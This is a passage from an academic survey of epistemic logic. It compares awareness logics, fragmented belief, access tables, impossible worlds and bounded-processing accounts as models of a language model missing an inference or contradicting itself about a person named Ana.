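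All five forms of omniscience described earlier fail for explicit belief, because an awareness set can leave out any sentence, including a logical truth, a consequence, or the conjunction of two claims it contains. William III can be aware of the sentence "England can avoid a war with France" without being aware of the equivalent sentence about nuclear war. But an awareness set could also contain "Ana is on the committee and Bob is too" and neither half of it, and the believer would then believe the conjunction without believing that Ana is on the committee. To rule out such cases, logicians often add conditions, such as requiring the set to contain every part of each sentence in it.

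One weakened form of closure survives with no extra conditions. Suppose that q follows from claims that someone explicitly believes, and that q is in their awareness set. They implicitly believe each of those claims, and implicit belief is closed under consequence, so they implicitly believe q. Since they also have q in view, they explicitly believe it. By the same reasoning, they believe every logical truth that they have in view. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, single out a version of this rule for knowledge. In the notation used here, it is

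(Bm ∧ B(m → o)) → (Ao → Eo).

The rule does not allow for someone who considers a claim that follows from their beliefs and is unsure whether it is true. Giordani's counterexample is a person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to work out whether a certain sentence is a theorem. They are aware of the sentence, so if it is a theorem, the logic implies that they already believe it, even though they have not yet worked out whether it is one.

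The incomplete Ana case raises the same problem. When the model replies that it does not know whether Ana is over 40, it mentions the claim it is supposed to be unaware of. Leaving o out of the awareness set makes sense only if being aware of a claim takes more than being able to mention it.

### Why an open world rules out contradiction

Awareness sets can account for the missing answer about Ana but not for the contradictory one. Suppose the believer leaves at least one world, t, open. They implicitly believe everything they explicitly believe, so all their explicit beliefs are true at t and therefore consistent. In the contradictory case, the model would have to explicitly believe m, m → o and ¬o, and no world makes all three true. Changing the awareness set can't help, because awareness only removes beliefs.

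Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, prove that any consistent list of claims about the world, as opposed to claims about the believer's own knowledge, can be exactly what someone explicitly believes. Their explicit beliefs can therefore leave out any consequence of what they believe, as long as those beliefs don't contradict each other.

People do contradict themselves, even when all the relevant information is in front of them. Parikh cites a well-known two-sentence puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 Michigan students answered wrongly. The tempting wrong answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Someone who accepts both statements in the puzzle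 and believes that the ball costs 10 cents has three beliefs that cannot all be true in any possible world.

The obvious way to allow the contradictory case is to drop the assumption that some world stays open, but this has an absurd result. If no world stays open, the model implicitly believes everything, and its explicit beliefs are simply the sentences in its awareness set. That set could be m, m → o and "Ana is 35", with nothing about pigs flying, so the model can hold contradictory beliefs without explicitly believing everything. However, the surviving closure rule then requires it to explicitly believe any claim that enters its awareness set. If a user asked whether pigs fly, and the question added that claim to the set, the model would have to say yes.

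Giordani makes a similar point about Gottlob Frege, who based arithmetic on an axiom called Law V. Bertrand Russell showed in a 1902 letter to Frege that the axiom leads to a contradiction. If some world must stay open, then Frege never explicitly believed Law V, since no world makes it true. If no world need stay open, he could have believed it, but he would also have believed its negation as soon as he was aware of that negation. Frege surely understood the negation of his axiom, but he did not believe it until Russell's letter.

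The same restriction applies to credences. When Halpern and Pucella add probabilities to an awareness structure, the probability of a claim is the probability of the set of worlds where it is true. Every world makes exactly one of o and ¬o true, so their probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the believer is aware of. The structure therefore cannot represent a model with a credence of 0.8 in o and 0.5 in ¬o, as in the earlier example. Halpern and Pucella conclude that the awareness approach captures some effects of limited resources on knowledge but none on probability.

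### Believers who know all the words

So far the awareness set could be any list. Many logicians and economists fix it by vocabulary instead, so that a believer has a sentence in view if and only if they have all the basic claims that it contains in view. This is a natural reading of "awareness", and it fits William III, but it makes the incomplete Ana case impossible:

1. Suppose that the model explicitly believes m and m → o.
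2. Then it has m → o in view. That sentence contains o, so it has o in view too.
3. It implicitly believes m and m → o. Implicit belief is closed under believed implication, so it implicitly believes o.
4. It implicitly believes o and has o in view, so it explicitly believes o.

The second step needs only the weaker condition that an awareness set contains the parts of every sentence in it. Giordani notes that this condition is intuitive but powerful, because it means that anyone who explicitly believes p and explicitly believes that p implies q also explicitly believes q.

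A limited vocabulary still blocks some consequences. "Ana is on the committee or England can avoid a nuclear war" follows from m, but someone without the concept of nuclear war will not believe it. If a believer knows every word in the language, however, the awareness set contains every sentence, so explicit belief is the same as implicit belief and the believer is again logically omniscient. Large language models are close to being such believers, since they have seen nearly every common word many times, and certainly "committee" and "over 40".

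A recent logic of ignorance has the same consequence. Kubyshkina and Petrolo assign each sentence a topic, which combines the topics of the basic claims in it. In their logic, a person is ignorant whether a claim is true if they don't grasp its topic, or if they leave open both worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false. A model that grasps the topic of m → o therefore grasps the topic of o. If m and m → o are true in every world the model leaves open, then so is o, and the model is not ignorant whether Ana is over 40.

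To describe a model that knows all the words but misses a consequence, we need a more demanding notion of awareness. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four notions in Fagin and Halpern's original work. They give different results for Ana:

| Sense of awareness | What it takes to be aware of o | Could the model lack it and still reply that it does not know whether Ana is over 40? |
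|---|---|---|
| Entertaining | having the concepts needed to think it | no, since it uses them in its reply |
| Attending | consciously thinking about it now | hardly, since the question is about it |
| Deliberating | having taken it into account in one's reasoning | yes, if it had not used the claim in its reasoning before the question |
| Deriving | being able to derive it within a given time | yes, if it answers before it can combine m and m → o |

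Elliott uses "consciously" in an account of human thinkers. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of attending to a claim is processing it as part of the current context.

Ordinary English also distinguishes being aware *of* a claim from being aware *that* it is true. A model can be aware of the claim that Ana is over 40, in that it can mention and discuss it, without being aware that she is over 40. For Elliott, being aware that p means knowing that p, so putting it into the definition of explicit belief would be circular. But Kubono and Tojo use "awareness that" for a wider group of notions, including having a truth that one can compute within a time limit. Their sense is more useful here because someone can check whether a model computes a claim within a limit.

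Kubono and Tojo keep to "awareness of" and fix a different problem. The closure rule that remains in Fagin and Halpern's logic requires an agent to be aware of the conclusion but not of the premises. Kubono and Tojo imagine two students in a geometry exam who must say whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned the three facts needed for the proof, but one does not have the exterior angle theorem in mind and gets stuck halfway. The question makes both students aware of the conclusion, so Fagin and Halpern's logic implies that both explicitly know it, even though only one can give the proof.

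Their repair adds worlds that the believer cannot tell apart because the difference between them is out of view. It also works for Ana, whose third session mentions her age but not the committee. Assume the model knows the rule about age in every world considered. This removes world 2, where Ana is on the committee but not over 40. The model's information singles out world 1, where she is on the committee and over 40. If Ana were not on the committee, the model would know nothing about her age, so it could not tell world 3, where she is over 40, from world 4, where she is not. Now suppose that m is out of view. World 1 then looks the same as world 3, because they differ only on m, and the model cannot tell world 3 from world 4. Ana is not over 40 in world 4, so the model does not explicitly know that she is. If someone mentions the committee, worlds 1 and 3 no longer look the same, and the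 model explicitly knows that Ana is over 40.

The repaired logic fits separate sessions better than the original does, since asking about o is no longer enough to make the model believe it. But once a user puts m and m → o into the same context as the question, the repaired logic also implies that the model will get the answer. A model that still replied that it did not know would be like a chess player who knows the rules and can see the whole board but overlooks a checkmate. Kubono and Tojo set such cases aside because the difficulty is how much the player would have to search.

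### Awareness as the output of an algorithm

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi modeled computation directly in their logic of algorithmic knowledge (1994). In Halpern and Pucella's summary, each believer has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The believer explicitly knows a sentence if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes". A sound algorithm returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every open world, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one.

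Suppose an algorithm stores m and m → o, and applies modus ponens at most k times before answering. With k = 0, it finds nothing about Ana's age and returns "?" for o, which is the incomplete case. With k = 1, it derives o and returns "Yes". Letting a language model write out reasoning before it answers is like raising k, though nobody knows the model's procedure in this much detail. In the original version, the algorithm also takes the believer's current state as an input. This is useful for language models because they can answer the same question differently in different contexts.

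An algorithm can also produce the contradictory case by returning "Yes" for m, m → o and "Ana is 35", and "No" for o. Such an algorithm is unsound, since o is true in the only world where m and m → o are both true. Halpern and Pucella observe that what a believer knows in this logic doesn't depend on which worlds they consider possible. The drawback of allowing unsound algorithms is therefore that the worlds serve only as a standard for judging the answers, and the algorithm alone has to explain them.

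Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, had already proposed a more structured version. A believer has a base set of sentences and a process of deduction that derives some of their consequences, but not necessarily all. Separating the two makes the theory easier to test than a list of answers. Suppose a model's process includes modus ponens, and the model can conclude from the rule about committee members that Ana is over 40. It should then be able to conclude the same about Bob if both premises about him are in its base set. If it can't, the description of its process is wrong.

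### Unawareness without sentences

Economists usually prefer to do without sentences. In their models, a claim is just the set of states of the world in which it is true, and knowledge is an operation on such sets. They became interested in awareness because people sign contracts and play games without having thought of everything that could happen. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that standard models of this kind cannot represent unawareness at all. Elliott, who argues against the philosophical assumptions behind the result, describes it as showing that three intuitive conditions rule out any real unawareness:

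- Someone who is unaware of a claim does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody knows, of a particular claim, that they are unaware of it.
- Someone who is unaware of a claim is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a believer is unaware of o in some state, and let u be the claim "the believer is unaware of o". The third condition implies that the believer is unaware of u, and the first then implies that they do not know that they do not know u. The second condition implies that there is no state in which they know u, so "the believer does not know u" is true in every state. Believers in a standard model know whatever is true in every state, so this believer knows that they do not know u, which contradicts what the first condition implied.

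Dropping the assumption that everyone knows whatever is true in every state doesn't help much. If knowledge is still closed under consequence, a believer who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. The logic of general awareness avoids this result because its awareness sets contain sentences, so "the believer does not know u" can be true in every world and still be missing from the believer's awareness set.

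Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper kept sets of states by using several spaces arranged in layers, each with its own vocabulary. In Ana's case, the richer space contains the four worlds in the table, while a poorer one has only two states, one where she is on the committee and one where she is not. A believer who has never thought about age considers only states in the poorer space possible. The claim that Ana is over 40 is neither true nor false there, so the believer neither knows it nor knows that they do not know it. The proof no longer works, because a claim about age cannot be true in every state of every layer.

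These layers separate vocabularies, so they have the same limitation as awareness fixed by vocabulary. Someone who has all the words is in the richest space and draws every consequence. For language models, the approach would suit a term coined after the training data ended, but not a missed inference about a committee.

Representing people who realise that they are missing something is a different problem. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, point out that the usual logics can't express knowledge that there are facts one is unaware of, unless it is knowledge about some specific fact. They add quantifiers, so that a formula can express "there is something of which I am unaware". Ågotnes and Alechina, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of Ann, who knows that Bill is aware of something that she is not. Such beliefs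 can guide action, as when a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist who may think of possibilities that the doctor has not. This kind of logic would be needed to represent a language model that admits it has probably overlooked some consequence of its answers, without identifying which one.

### Becoming aware

A believer may later draw a consequence that it has missed. The journal version of *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* included a way to add time, which could be used to model learning and forgetting. Johan van Benthem and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada went further in *The Dynamics of Awareness* (2010), which treats explicit knowledge as the result of the believer's actions. Observing a fact removes worlds, considering a sentence adds it to the awareness set, and another operation drops it from the set.

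In Ana's case, observation and consideration have different effects. The model begins with only world 1 open and with m and m → o in its awareness set. Telling it that Ana is over 40 would remove no world, because its information already rules out the worlds where she is not. Considering o adds o to the set, and by the surviving closure rule the model then believes it. If this description is right, a model that is aware of both premises and is asked directly about o should say yes without new evidence. If it says yes only after writing out the inference, considering the claim was not enough, and the description must also include a separate inference step.

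Plato's *Meno*, which Parikh discusses, has an early example of this. Socrates asks an enslaved boy how long the side of a square must be to have twice the area of a square with side two. The boy first suggests four, which gives an area of sixteen instead of eight, and then three, which gives nine. He finally accepts that the side of the new square should be the diagonal of the old one. Socrates claims to have told him nothing and concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along. But the boy had the question in view from the start and answered it wrongly twice. Socrates' later questions not only brought the conclusion to his attention but also took him through the steps in the right order. A user can lead a language model to an answer in much the same way with a series of leading questions, so the answer may depend a good deal on those questions.

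Becoming aware can also affect credences. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) starts from a logic that combines awareness with probabilistic beliefs, which can describe believers who are uncertain as well as unaware.

### Whether awareness sets explain anything

If the awareness set can be any list of sentences, a theorist can always choose one that gives the observed answers. Halpern and Pucella show how in their review of earlier results. For any finite list, such as the sentences a language model affirmed in a test, if no world is open and the awareness set is that list, the believer explicitly believes exactly the sentences on it. So without extra conditions, the general logic has no laws of its own about explicit belief, and no pattern of answers could count against it. Requiring an open world excludes contradictory lists, but a theorist could still explain any missing answer by leaving that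 sentence out of the awareness set.

Konolige (1986), an early critic of awareness logics, responded in *What Awareness Isn't* with what his subtitle calls "a sentential view", on which beliefs are sentences that the believer stores or derives. Someone who holds this view might well ask what possible worlds add, since a list of sentences already determines what the believer explicitly believes.

Parikh objects that logicians began with a theory that makes everyone omniscient and then adjusted it, without first settling how to measure what someone believes. His example is Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, it is true in every possible world, so everyone implicitly believes it. On the awareness approach, a mathematician could then fail to explicitly believe it only by being unaware of it, but mathematicians have been thinking about it since the eighteenth century.

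This objection seems decisive against the vocabulary and attention senses of awareness. A defender can reply that awareness means being able to derive the claim within a given time, and that nobody has derived this one. The reply is consistent, but on its own it only restates that nobody has a proof. It becomes informative when we can find out what a believer can derive without asking whether they believe it.

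Several logicians have tried to explain where the awareness set comes from. In the logic of Lorini and Song (2022), a believer's belief base determines what they are aware of, so a theorist cannot choose the two separately. Giordani reverses the order of definition, starting with explicit beliefs as the sentences in the believer's database and defining implicit beliefs as whatever follows from them. This corrects another fault in the awareness approach, which lets someone implicitly believe a claim unrelated to their explicit beliefs. It also allows a person to consider a theorem without explicitly believing it, because the theorem may not be in the database. But the database is another list of sentences, and someone still has to find out what is in it.

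A language model offers some ways to do this that a person does not. A tester can read everything in the model's context, including any reasoning it wrote before answering, and could count a claim as in view only if it appears there. The surviving closure rule would then make a prediction that could turn out false. Suppose the model affirmed m and m → o, wrote "so is Ana over 40?" in its reasoning, and still answered that it did not know. The tester would have to give up either the rule or this measure of awareness. The measure could also miss things, since a model may make an inference internally without writing any of it down.

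## Divided belief and impossible worlds as models of contradictory answers

Awareness sets can explain why a language model misses the fact that Ana is over 40, but not why it says that she is 35. Several philosophers and logicians have dropped the assumption that a believer uses all of its beliefs at once, which allows for that answer. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. A street and a railway that fit the first two descriptions must be at least 50 degrees apart, so, as in Ana's case, any two of the claims can be true together but all three can't.

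Lewis explained his inconsistent beliefs by saying that they came in overlapping fragments. One fragment contained the claim about the street, another contained the claim about the railway, and both contained the claim that the two were parallel. Different situations brought different fragments into use, and he never used the whole system at once. So he did not believe the conjunction of the three claims, and he did not believe everything, although the standard account implies that he did. When he put the fragments together, his beliefs changed immediately, and he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

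On this account, a person believes a claim if it is true according to at least one fragment of their beliefs. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment is closed under ordinary logic. If so, an inference from a single premise is safe, because it cannot mix fragments. An inference from two or more premises may fail, even the step from p and q to "p and q". Some logicians wanted to contain contradictions by banning inferences to irrelevant conclusions, such as that pigs fly. Lewis replied that relevance has little to do with it, since nothing could be more relevant to two claims than their conjunction. One could instead count as beliefs only the claims that are true according to every fragment, but then Lewis would have had no belief about which way the street ran.

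Robert Stalnaker developed the same idea in his book *Inquiry* (1984) and in later papers on omniscience. He held that a person's beliefs are a set of possible worlds, so he needed to explain how anyone could miss a consequence of their own beliefs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes his view that a person can be in two stable belief states at the same time, each of which affects behavior in different kinds of situation. A person who believes p in one state and p → q in the other may never conclude q.

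Dividing beliefs does not help with logical and mathematical truths, because they are true in every world of every fragment. To explain how people can fail to know these truths, Stalnaker argued that they may lack information about what a sentence means. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone walking around in a T-shirt who says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They know it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but not how the Fahrenheit scale works. Ana's case doesn't need this addition, since her age and her place on the committee could both have been different.

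### A logic with several sets of worlds

The logic of local reasoning, from the same 1985 paper as the logic of general awareness, makes the idea of fragments precise. Fagin and Halpern describe the believer as a "society of minds". At each world, the believer has one or more nonempty sets of open worlds, each of which is a frame of mind. Bp is true if and only if p is true at every world in at least one of the sets.

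In the earlier table of four worlds, Ana is on the committee in worlds 1 and 2 and over 40 in worlds 1 and 3. The contradictory case needs three frames of mind:

| Frame of mind | Worlds it leaves open | Claim true in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 1, 2 | m: on the committee |
| Rule | 1, 3, 4 | m → o |
| Age | 2, 4 | ¬o: not over 40 |

The committee and rule frames share world 1, the committee and age frames share world 2, and the rule and age frames share world 4, but no world is in all three. The language model therefore believes three claims that cannot all be true, although each frame is consistent and so is each pair of frames. It does not believe that pigs fly, as long as each frame contains a world where they don't.

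This model does not believe o, because every frame includes a world where Ana is not over 40. If it combines the committee and rule frames into a single frame containing only world 1, it believes o in that frame and ¬o in the age frame. It still does not believe "o and ¬o", since no world makes that true and no frame is empty. If we instead remove the age frame from the original three, we get the incomplete case, in which the model believes m and m → o but has no belief about whether Ana is over 40.

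If a believer has only two frames and believes all three claims about Ana, at least two of the claims must be true throughout the same frame. Any two of them imply that the remaining one is false, so the believer believes both that claim and its negation. A believer with three frames can avoid this. *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief* (2005) studies an infinite hierarchy of related logics, in which progressively weaker rules replace the rule that a believer who believes each of two claims also believes their conjunction.

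Fagin and Halpern define implicit belief by pooling the information in all the frames. In the contradictory case, no world fits the pooled information, so the model implicitly believes everything. This is harmless in the logic of local reasoning because the model's explicit beliefs depend on the separate frames. In the awareness logic, a model with no possible worlds left had to accept any claim it became aware of.

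Divided belief leaves much of logical omniscience in place. The believer still believes every logical truth and every consequence of any single belief, however remote, so William III would still have believed the claim about nuclear war.

### When each part is active

The logic of local reasoning does not specify when a believer uses which frame of mind. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) shows why this matters with the example of a witness to a crime. When the witness looks at a line-up, she confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces. When she works with a police artist, she just as confidently describes a fat face without a beard. Another witness might do the reverse. The logic describes both witnesses in the same way, because each has one frame of mind in which the criminal had a beard and one in which he did not, even though they would give the police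 different answers.

Elga and Rayo therefore represent a state of mind as an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a situation in which the person has to choose or answer, with the information available to them in that condition. In one of their examples, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. The information is the same in both cases, much as a phone book sorted by name contains the same listings as one sorted by number.

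For a language model, prompts could serve as elicitation conditions. In the contradictory Ana case, part of the table might be:

| Elicitation condition | Available information |
|---|---|
| A question about who is on the committee | Ana is on the committee |
| A question about the committee's rules | If Ana is on the committee, she is over 40 |
| A question about Ana's personal details | Ana is 35 |

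It is hard to decide how finely to divide the prompts. If every wording counts as a separate condition, the table is just a list of the model's answers and can't be wrong. Elga and Rayo recommend conditions narrow enough to capture as much of the believer's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to describe it systematically. The table above meets this standard only if it also holds for prompts that nobody used to make it. For example, a model that gives Ana's age as 35 should also give a birth year that fits, even when the user writes in French.

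Dividing conditions by time may still be too coarse. Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* adapts an example from Stalnaker about a shrewd chess player who gives terrible advice. The player can play expertly and advise his friends badly in the same minute, so different beliefs must be guiding his moves and his advice. Similarly, a language model organising a dinner for the over-40s might send Ana an invitation while telling the user that she is 35. The access table would then need separate rows for acting and answering.

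On the logic of local reasoning, the model believes that Ana is 35 if that is true throughout one frame of mind. Elga and Rayo think that a single row of a table doesn't settle what someone believes. As a rule of thumb, they hold that it is right to attribute a belief to someone when that person's table predicts enough of the behaviour that people normally associate with the belief. If the model gave Ana's age as 35 in response to one unusual prompt but otherwise treated her as over 40, we could reasonably say that it believed she was over 40.

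Access tables can also contain credences. In an earlier example, a model had a credence of 0.8 that Ana is over 40 and a credence of 0.5 that she is not, which no single coherent set of credences allows. In an access table, the questions "Is Ana over 40?" and "Is Ana not over 40?" can have separate rows. The first row has credences of 0.8 that she is over 40 and 0.2 that she is not, and the second has 0.5 for each. Each row is coherent, and the conflict appears only when someone compares answers from different rows.

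### Worlds where the contradiction is true

Impossible worlds can model contradictory beliefs without dividing them. The believer has a single set of open worlds, some of which may be logically impossible. Hintikka took this approach in *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), using models developed by the logician Veikko Rantala. In these models, investigating the world is like drawing balls from an urn, and in an impossible world the urn's contents may change between draws. Someone who thinks only a few draws ahead might not notice the change. Rantala later proposed a much more liberal version, in which an impossible world can make any sentences true and any others false.

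In the liberal version, the contradictory Ana case is easy to describe. Let world 5 be an impossible world where m, m → o and ¬o are all true and pigs do not fly. If the language model leaves only world 5 open, the model believes all three claims about Ana and does not believe that pigs fly.

The problem with this approach is that it can produce any list of beliefs, as unrestricted awareness sets can. A theorist leaves open only an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. Belief then has no logic, so someone could believe that it is sunny and windy without believing that it is sunny.

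The obvious remedy, allowing only "subtle" impossible worlds that never break a simple rule of logic, brings back logical omniscience. This is because a chain of simple steps can lead to a conclusion that is not obvious. Suppose that A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to A₁₀₀. If an impossible world makes A₁ true but not A₁₀₀, then some sentence in the chain is not true there even though the one before it is. The world breaks a simple rule at that step, so it is not subtle. If we exclude all such worlds, everyone who believes A₁ also believes A₁₀₀.

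Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give the corresponding argument for credences. If a credence function respects an implication, it gives the conclusion at least as much credence as the premise. A function that respects every step in the chain satisfies

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(A₁₀₀),

so it also respects the implication from A₁ to A₁₀₀. No single credence function can respect all the obvious implications and ignore the others.

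Jago defends impossible worlds in *The Impossible* (2014). He accepts that a limited believer must miss an obvious step somewhere, but argues that it is never determinate which one. Similarly, when grains are removed one at a time from a heap of sand, no particular grain seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap. The comparison suits long proofs better than Ana's case, which has only one step. A model that believes m and m → o but not o has missed that step.

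Egan compares belief to an atlas, from which people choose different maps to steer by, and argues that a single inconsistent state is the wrong description of people like Lewis. In Egan's example, Lewis would have pointed across the street if asked on Nassau Street which way was north, and along the tracks if asked on the train. Each action makes sense on a consistent map of Princeton, but the two maps conflict. It is unclear how someone would act if they were always guided by one geometrically impossible map. Impossible worlds allow for inconsistent beliefs, but they don't explain why a person acts on one belief in one situation and a conflicting one in another.

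The same objection applies to world 5. If it represented everything the language model believed about Ana, the model would believe in every session that she is not over 40. The description would not explain why the model counts her as over 40 when someone asks about the committee but gives her age as 35 when someone asks for it.

### Spreading logic across the rows

Elga and Rayo use access tables to avoid the dilemma about obvious steps. They require a competent reasoner in a given condition to respect the obvious implications among the sentences that are salient, meaning at the front of the reasoner's mind. Each row of the table therefore contains some logical information, but no row has to contain all of it. They apply this to Frege, who did not see that his axiom led to a contradiction. Every obvious step was available to him in some condition, and the contradiction became available when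 Russell's letter drew his attention to the relevant case.

Their example of reasoning is a bet that Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty offers to Dr Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is

((S ∧ ¬W) ∨ S) ∧ (¬(W ∧ S) ∧ ((S ∧ W) ∨ W)).

The part before the central "and" is true exactly when S is, and the last part is true exactly when W is. The part between them denies that S and W are both true, so the sentence is a contradiction. Watson does not see this at first, and any credence above 0.05 would make the bet look worth taking. Before deciding, he attends to one small part of the sentence at a time. Each step makes a little more logical information available, and Elga and Rayo assume that this information spreads to every row of his table. By the end, his credence in the sentence is zero and he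 declines the bet.

A language model does something similar when it writes out its reasoning. Each sentence becomes part of the context for the next, so a claim that was not salient in the user's question can become salient as the model writes. On this account, a model that gives Ana's age as 35 when it answers immediately might give a different answer if it first wrote down that she was on the committee and what the rule required.

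*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reports an objection from Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang and illustrates it with three formulas. Suppose that in some condition a person can see that s₁ implies s₂ and that s₂ implies s₃. The model gives that condition one coherent probability function, which must also reflect that s₁ implies s₃, even though the person might not be able to see this. The result may be tolerable with three formulas, since most people who can see both steps will connect them. It is much less plausible when all the steps of a long proof are available in the same condition.

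### Combining three facts but not eight

Schwarz (2026) objects to impossible worlds and to existing models of divided belief. He describes making a chess move that allowed his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. He knew where every piece was and how each could move. If someone had talked him through the checkmate, he would already have known each step. On the impossible-worlds account, he must have left open a situation in which his move was safe. But he can't say what that situation would be like. It isn't one where the bishop can't move, or one where its move poses no threat. In his view, the account treats a failure to access information as ignorance.

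He makes the same point with an explanation he gave his ten-year-old daughter. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For example, 57 is five tens plus seven, which is the same as five nines plus 12. Five nines are divisible by 3, so 57 is divisible by 3 exactly when 12 is. She already knew each of these facts, and the explanation helped her put them together.

Divided belief does better because it treats the problem as one of access. But Schwarz points out that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight. The models he knows of do not explain this, because they imply that a person can combine all the facts if they are in one fragment, but not even two if each is in its own fragment.

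The logic of local reasoning can at least describe such a person. Suppose there are eight independent facts and the person has a separate frame of mind for each set of three, making 56 frames. The person then believes the conjunction of any three facts but never of four or more. However, we chose the frames to produce this result, and they don't explain why the limit is three or why it might rise to five after a good night's sleep.

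*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that the limit lies in how a system processes its representations, and that its beliefs need not be divided. It starts with a simple machine that Stalnaker described. One component registers whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, the machine has the information that their sum is even, since both are odd. But nothing it does depends on that information until someone adds a component that compares the other two.

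A more elaborate machine tests whether one formula implies another. It applies a rule of inference repeatedly to the first formula and reports an implication if it reaches the second within a time limit. It may have time to get from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₃ separately, but not from s₁ to s₃. This is the pattern that was a problem for access tables. The time limit would also explain why someone can combine three facts but not eight. It resembles the limit on the reasoner described earlier, who can apply modus ponens only k times before answering.

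The article rejects divided belief as an explanation even of the Princeton case. If one fragment contained the claims that the street ran east-west and that the railway was parallel to it, it also implied that the railway did not run north-south. There should be some situation in which Lewis would have acted on that conclusion, but perhaps there was none. Three separate fragments, like the three frames of mind in Ana's case, would avoid this problem, but they would not help with facts that a person clearly has in mind together, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard.

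A drawback of the processing account is that it makes no predictions about a particular reasoner until someone finds out how that reasoner works, which the article leaves to empirical research. Access tables can describe a person and a machine in the same terms because they don't specify a mechanism. The processing account defines access relative to a condition and a purpose, much as Elga and Rayo do, but the two approaches differ on whether the information available in a condition must be coherent and closed under logic. On this point the processing account seems more realistic. Schwarz suspects that there may be no simple general theory, because retrieval can fail for many reasons, including poor indexing and the difficulty of converting information from one format to another.

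### Keeping a contradiction until it comes into view

Kristina Gogoladze's *Evidence-Based Belief Revision for Non-Omniscient Agents* (2016) develops a logic for what happens after a believer discovers a conflict, which is not the main subject of any of the models above. The agent's explicit beliefs are a finite list of sentences that need not be closed under any rule of logic. The list may be inconsistent, as long as it does not contain an explicit contradiction. A language model could therefore have m, m → o and ¬o on its list until it derived a contradiction from them.

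Once the agent notices the contradiction, it has to give up a belief. If all its beliefs are equally plausible, it may have no way to choose, and it could keep dropping a belief and adding it again. Gogoladze solves this by having the agent store pieces of evidence and compute its beliefs from them, so that the beliefs never include an explicit contradiction even when the evidence does. In Ana's case, the evidence might be a list of members, a copy of the rules and an old newspaper profile that gives her age. If the agent trusts the profile least, it can stop believing that she is 35 and still remember that the profile gives that age.

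Gogoladze's logic differs from paraconsistent logics, which block the inference from a contradiction to every other statement. She objects that these logics allow that believing a contradiction can be rational, so they give the agent no reason to correct it. Her agent reasons sensibly with inconsistent beliefs but never knowingly keeps a contradiction. Her logic therefore describes bounded awareness and excludes incoherent belief in the narrow sense. The author in the preface paradox, who sees that her beliefs conflict and reasonably keeps them, would be a difficult case for it.

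### What each model predicts

The models make different predictions about how a language model's answers should change when a user puts m, m → o and Ana's age into one context, or gives the model more room to reason. No published test appears to compare them in this way, so the predictions in this table are a reconstruction:

| Model | Separate sessions | All three claims in one context | More written reasoning |
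|---|---|---|---|
| Local reasoning | contradictions between frames, none within a frame | no prediction without a rule for merging frames | no change within a frame |
| Access tables | contradictions that follow the kind of question | an obvious conflict becomes available | more conflicts become available |
| Unrestricted impossible worlds | any answers | any answers | any answers |
| Limited processing | contradictions where the model does not retrieve and compare claims | fewer errors, but more as the number of claims grows | fewer errors |
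| Revision on noticing | contradictions may persist | the model gives up a claim if it notices the conflict | the model is more likely to notice |

If the model's beliefs are divided by topic, its answers should be consistent within each topic and contradict each other only across topics. A part that contains m and m → o should also produce their consequences, so in a session about the committee the model should deny that Ana is too young to be a member. In a session about her personal details, it should treat her as 35 throughout. If it affirms m and m → o but gives her age as 35 in the same session, the division by topic does not explain that answer.

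If a model's contradictory claims belong to separate parts of its beliefs, presenting them together should remove many of the contradictions. Researchers have found that asking related questions together can remove incoherence in models' stated probabilities. But we would also expect an improvement if the model's processing were limited, so this result doesn't favour either account. A better test would keep all the claims in one context and increase their number from three to eight. If the beliefs were merely divided, this should bring them together, and the model should do about as well with eight claims as with three. If processing is the limit, the model should do worse as the number grows, and written reasoning should recover some of the loss.

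The change may also be temporary. Lewis corrected his beliefs about Princeton permanently, but a language model returns to its earlier state when a new session starts with nothing carried over from the last one. It may agree that Ana must be over 40 when a prompt contains all three claims, then give her age as 35 again in the next session. An access table allows for this because it treats the joint prompt and the question about her age as different conditions.

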